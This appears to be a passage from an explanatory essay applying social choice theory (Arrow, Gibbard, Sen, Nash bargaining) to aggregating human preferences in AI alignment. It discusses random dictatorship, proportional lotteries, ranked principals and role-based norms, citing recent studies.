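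In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that maximal lotteries also ignore large minorities. If 51 per cent of people prefer A to B, the lottery always selects A, but if two in every hundred people then switch to B, it always selects B. RLHF does the same if it has no penalty for changing the chatbot.

### Drawing a person at random

A random dictatorship picks a person by lot and does what that person wants. With 51 people for A and 49 for B, it chooses A 51 per cent of the time. If the rule copies the whole ranking of the person drawn, each draw produces an ordering, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence, but makes that person a dictator. Before the draw, nobody has that power, but the rule offers only a lottery over rankings. It therefore gives up social ordering if we judge it before the draw, and non-dictatorship if we judge it afterwards.

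The main advantage of random dictatorship is that nobody gains by lying. Your stated preferences matter only if the rule picks you, and then you want it to follow your true ones. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if people may have any preferences over the outcomes, random dictatorships are the only rules under which nobody gains by lying and an outcome that everyone ranks first is always chosen.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues apply this idea to a model that repeatedly chooses between two options. They assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as how many years of life a transplant would add.

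- The impact of a model is the average effect of its choices on those features, compared with tossing a coin. Notation: ψ = E[α(p − ½)], where α is the first option's features minus the second's, p is the probability that the model picks the first option, and E averages over the questions that the model will face. Person i's welfare is θᵢ · ψ, where θᵢ lists i's weights on the features.

Averaging the impacts of two models also averages the welfare each person gets from them. So instead of building a model for every person and drawing one by lot, a developer can build a single model that chooses partly at random. This model can give each person the same expected welfare as the lottery would, exactly or as closely as we like.

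Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons has the same impact as drawing a random annotator for each question, if the training questions match those it will face. This is compatible with the result that fitted scores follow the Borda count, under which annotators can gain by lying, because the developer uses the scores differently in each case. In the proof, the model picks an answer as often as its scores predict that annotators would. Training that pushes a chatbot hard towards the highest score makes it almost certain to pick the top answer, even when that answer scores only slightly higher than the others.

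### Four tests of random dictatorship

Wojtowicz and colleagues used existing data on people's choices in four areas. They fitted each person's weights to that person's own choices and found the model that would maximise total welfare, measured as the gain over tossing a coin. They then calculated how much of that welfare would be lost under a random dictatorship in which everybody had the same chance of selection.

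| Choice | Data | Welfare lost | Choices that the weights predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two patients gets a kidney | About 400 choices per person, five features | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better | 2,387 annotators with at least 20 choices each, 15 features | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Who receives donated food | 19 people involved in a food-rescue programme, 45 choices each, seven features | 31.0% | 79.5% |
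| Which group to save in a trolley problem | People with 100 to 500 choices each, 20 features | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The losses are larger where majorities are smaller. If people split 80 to 20 and the larger side's choice has the higher total welfare, a random dictatorship picks the other choice a fifth of the time, so it achieves only 60 per cent of the possible welfare gain over a coin toss.

The last column gives accuracy on choices not used in the fitting. For trolley problems, accuracy is only 10 points better than guessing, so the figure of 41.8 per cent deserves little confidence. All four figures also depend on estimating strength of preference from how consistently people choose, so they understate the preferences of anyone who chooses carelessly.

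A random dictatorship can do much worse than it did in these tests. Suppose nine people each prefer y to x by one unit of utility, and a tenth prefers x to y by ten. The total utility is higher for x, but the rule picks y 90 per cent of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no way of setting each person's probability of being drawn removes this danger.

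The developer sets those probabilities before anyone states a preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the developer power, but note that RLHF already involves a similar choice, because somebody selects the annotators.

### Proportional answers

Kim and colleagues want each option's probability to reflect how many people rank it first.

- Population-proportional alignment requires every option to get at least some fixed fraction of its proportional share. Notation: π(y) ≥ α × w(y) for every option y, where π(y) is the probability of y, w(y) is the share of people who rank y first, and α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that may depend on the population.

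A random dictatorship meets this requirement perfectly, with α = 1. But developers often have only anonymous pairwise comparisons, which don't always reveal people's favourites.

| Population | Result of every pairwise vote | Random dictatorship | Kim and colleagues' rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half ABC, half CBA | Tie | A 50%, C 50% | A, B and C a third each |
| Half BAC, half CAB | Tie | B 50%, C 50% | A, B and C a third each |

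The comparisons are the same in both populations, so no rule that uses only comparisons can give each population its proportional result.

Kim and colleagues' rule instead uses an upper limit on the share of people who could rank each option first. This limit is the option's lowest win rate against any other option. For example, if A wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with B but only 30 per cent of those with C, at most 30 per cent of people can rank A first. The rule makes each option's probability proportional to its limit. When 60 per cent of people rank the options ABC and 40 per cent rank them BCA, the limits for A, B and C are 60, 40 and 0 per cent. The rule then gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, matching the share of people who rank each first. Fully trained RLHF would always give B, and NLHF would always give A.

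Like every lottery, this rule produces no social ordering. It also does not always follow majority rule, because a proportional lottery can't always choose an option that beats every other without leaving the minority's favourite no chance of being chosen. Kim and colleagues include a setting that gradually shifts their rule from proportionality towards majority rule. They also prove that a group making up 40 per cent of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above 70 per cent by lying.

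In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the rule's choice to a random film 60 per cent of the time, and the worst-served group got 49 per cent of its proportional share. People preferred the choices made by RLHF and NLHF to a random film more often, 78 and 77 per cent of the time, but those methods gave at least one group nothing. The evidence from language models is weaker. In one test, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours, and the worst-served group got only 9 per cent of its share. In another, GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons in place of people.

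Proportionality makes sense for films and colours, where a minority's taste is as good as anyone else's. It is a bad rule for dangerous requests, because if 2 per cent of people most want the answer that helps with a cyberattack, a proportional chatbot must sometimes give it.

### Bargaining from a fallback point

Principals can also bargain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose a fair bargain.

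- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of people's gains over a fallback point, which is what each of them gets if they fail to agree. Notation: among the options with Uᵢ(x) ≥ dᵢ for every person i, choose the one that maximises (U₁(x) − d₁) × … × (Uₙ(x) − dₙ), where dᵢ is person i's utility at the fallback point.

Suppose two departments share an AI agent that can work for ten hours a week, and each department's utility is the number of hours it gets.

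| If they fail to agree | Department 1's bargain | Department 2's bargain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each gets two hours and the agent is otherwise idle | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Department 1 gets six hours and department 2 gets none | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The method doesn't require comparing one department's utilities with another's. It resembles ranking options by the product of people's utilities, but uses the fallback point as the meaningful zero that such a ranking needs. A constant added to one department's scale cancels out when we subtract the fallback.

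The method violates independence because the choice between the two bargains depends on a third option, the fallback, even though each department gets the same utility from each bargain in both rows.

Whoever sets the fallback therefore has much of the power. If department 1 owns the agent and can shut the other department out, it gets most of the hours without being a dictator. A party that can do serious damage if talks fail may get better terms, because that threat makes the other side's fallback worse. We could require a fair fallback, such as tossing a coin for all ten hours, but then we have to decide what is fair before the bargaining begins.

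Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a related method that sets a minimum level of welfare for each person and maximises total welfare above those levels. The minimum could be the welfare a person would get from a coin toss between the two options or from a random dictatorship. In their data on chatbot answers, some annotators did worse than under a coin toss even when the model maximised total welfare. A minimum prevents this by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. But a few people whose preferences were hard to satisfy caused most of the welfare loss to everyone else. The method also requires comparing utilities, as before.

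### Ranked principals

A developer can instead rank the principals. Suppose an assistant gives first priority to the instructions of the company that trained it, then to those of a shop that uses it to serve customers, and then to those of the customer. Arrow didn't write about instructions, so what follows applies his definition but is not an established result.

If the company's strict preferences prevail on every pair of answers, the company is a dictator. This is true even if it doesn't care about most of what customers ask and lets them choose any recipe they like, because its preference about recipes would prevail if it had one.

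The company is no longer a dictator if its priority is limited in scope. Suppose its priority covers only requests about weapons, the shop's covers only which products the assistant discusses, and the customer decides everything else. The company then can't overrule a customer about a recipe. But under Arrow's other conditions, anyone with power over one pair of options has power over every pair, so an arrangement that keeps the company's power limited must violate one of those conditions.

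Limited priority also gives each of at least two parties control over a pair of alternatives, as Sen's minimal liberty requires, so it conflicts with weak Pareto when the domain is unrestricted. An assistant can avoid the conflict by checking only who is entitled to decide each matter, without looking for an outcome that all its principals would prefer.

A fixed prohibition, by contrast, binds every principal, including the company. If the assistant refuses to help anyone build a biological weapon, Arrow would call this part of the rule "imposed", because the result doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The prohibition violates weak Pareto if every principal wants the weapon, but the violation is justified because the likely victims aren't among the principals.

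These limits constrain the company only if it can't change them on its own. If it can rewrite them whenever it dislikes an answer, it can get its way on every pair of options, which makes it a dictator in practice regardless of the published ranking.

### Private choices and meddlesome preferences

One response to Sen's liberal paradox is to ignore people's preferences about what happens to others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, calls these preferences "nosy". We can call an assistant's help "liberal" if it ignores nosy preferences and lets each person decide their own private matters. In Sen's example, Lewd's assistant would then ignore Prude's objections to what Lewd reads.

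Liberal assistance uses information about whose life each choice concerns and, like Mori's rule, gives up weak Pareto.

But we can't ignore every nosy preference. The chapter's examples include wanting to stop other people from seeing bomb-making instructions and wanting AI systems not to deceive users. Few liberals would want an assistant to disregard these. Whether a nosy preference should count depends on whether the choice it concerns can harm someone besides the person making it, and people often disagree about that.

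An assistant may also refuse a request in order to protect the user. The chapter calls this paternalism and suggests that it may be justified when the user lacks important information, has impaired judgment or risks irreversible harm. It recommends that the system explain why it is intervening and let users insist on their original choice. This is sensible when the risk falls on the user, as with a risky diet, but not when the user wants to harm someone else, such as by poisoning a neighbour. A request for instructions on making drugs may involve both kinds of risk, so the assistant has to judge who could be harmed before deciding whether the user may insist.

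Even in private matters, it can be hard to know what someone wants. The chapter describes a smart pantry that records a user eating Doritos whenever they are available and infers that he prefers them. But he may want to eat better and only lack the willpower when the packet is in front of him. If so, buying more Doritos would match his behaviour without helping him.

### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than aim to satisfy combined preferences. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the rules of the road. An assistant should help its user without harming others, admit when it is unsure what the user wants, and leave hard personal choices to the user.

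Reinforcement learning from human feedback already relies partly on judgments rather than personal preferences. Developers usually ask annotators which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would personally enjoy. The replies are evidence about a standard, so counting them equally may be a mistake. If most annotators don't notice an antisemitic trope, a majority vote on harmfulness will miss it. Giving more weight to the people the trope targets may produce a more accurate judgment.

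In another of their examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers may correctly measure enjoyment, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should reproduce the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto.

This approach gives up Arrow's requirement of a complete social ordering. The rules of the road forbid driving through a red light, but they don't rank every possible journey. The approach also uses information about roles, rights and reasons that rankings leave out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people who can't agree how to rank all consequences may still agree on a limited set of rules. This is plausible for traffic, where nearly everybody benefits from having some rule, but less so for what a chatbot should tell people about abortion.

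### Who chooses the norms

One objection is that somebody still has to choose the norms. If three groups rank three possible norms ABC, BCA and CAB, voting on norms leads to the same cycle as voting on answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the related worry that people may not agree on any norm, and offer several replies.

- A system could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, which saves the cost of actual negotiations.
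- Where a system hardly affects outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own.
- Where systems can do serious harm, people have strong reasons to agree at least on minimum safety standards.
- Combining preferences also requires an agreement, about how to compare and weigh everyone's preferences, and that agreement is probably harder to reach.

The argument for separate systems is the strongest, because separate systems remove the need for a collective choice. Hypothetical agreement is a weaker basis, since somebody has to decide what people would have agreed to, and a developer may conclude that they would have agreed with him or her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that norms should be justified to each person on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. Either every objection counts, which gives each person a veto, as in the largest of Gibbard's oligarchies, or somebody has to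 judge which objections are reasonable.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we must also ask whose interests count. He distinguishes "shareholders", who build, sell, regulate or use a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. The groups overlap, but he expects the most serious failures where they don't overlap.

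His main example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Because nobody can observe future crime, developers train the software on past arrests, which partly measure where the police have been. The police then send more officers to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, make more arrests there, and feed those arrests back into the software. The police department may be satisfied with the system, but the residents it harms have the least power to correct it.

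Arrow's theorem takes the list of people as given, so it doesn't address whether affected people have been left off. A random dictatorship among police officers gives every officer an equal chance of deciding the outcome and residents no chance. LaCroix expects conflicts between groups like these to grow as developers build more general systems that affect more kinds of people. He contrasts these systems with AlphaFold, which has the narrow task of predicting protein structures and involves few people with conflicting aims.

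LaCroix concludes that alignment is an ongoing problem of governance, in which institutions must let affected people contest how a system works. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that somebody has to choose the norms, because it allows for that choice and focuses on how others can challenge it. It leaves open who should serve in those institutions and how they should vote. A committee that has to rank three or more norms is still subject to Arrow's theorem, but it can hear from the people affected and revise its decision.
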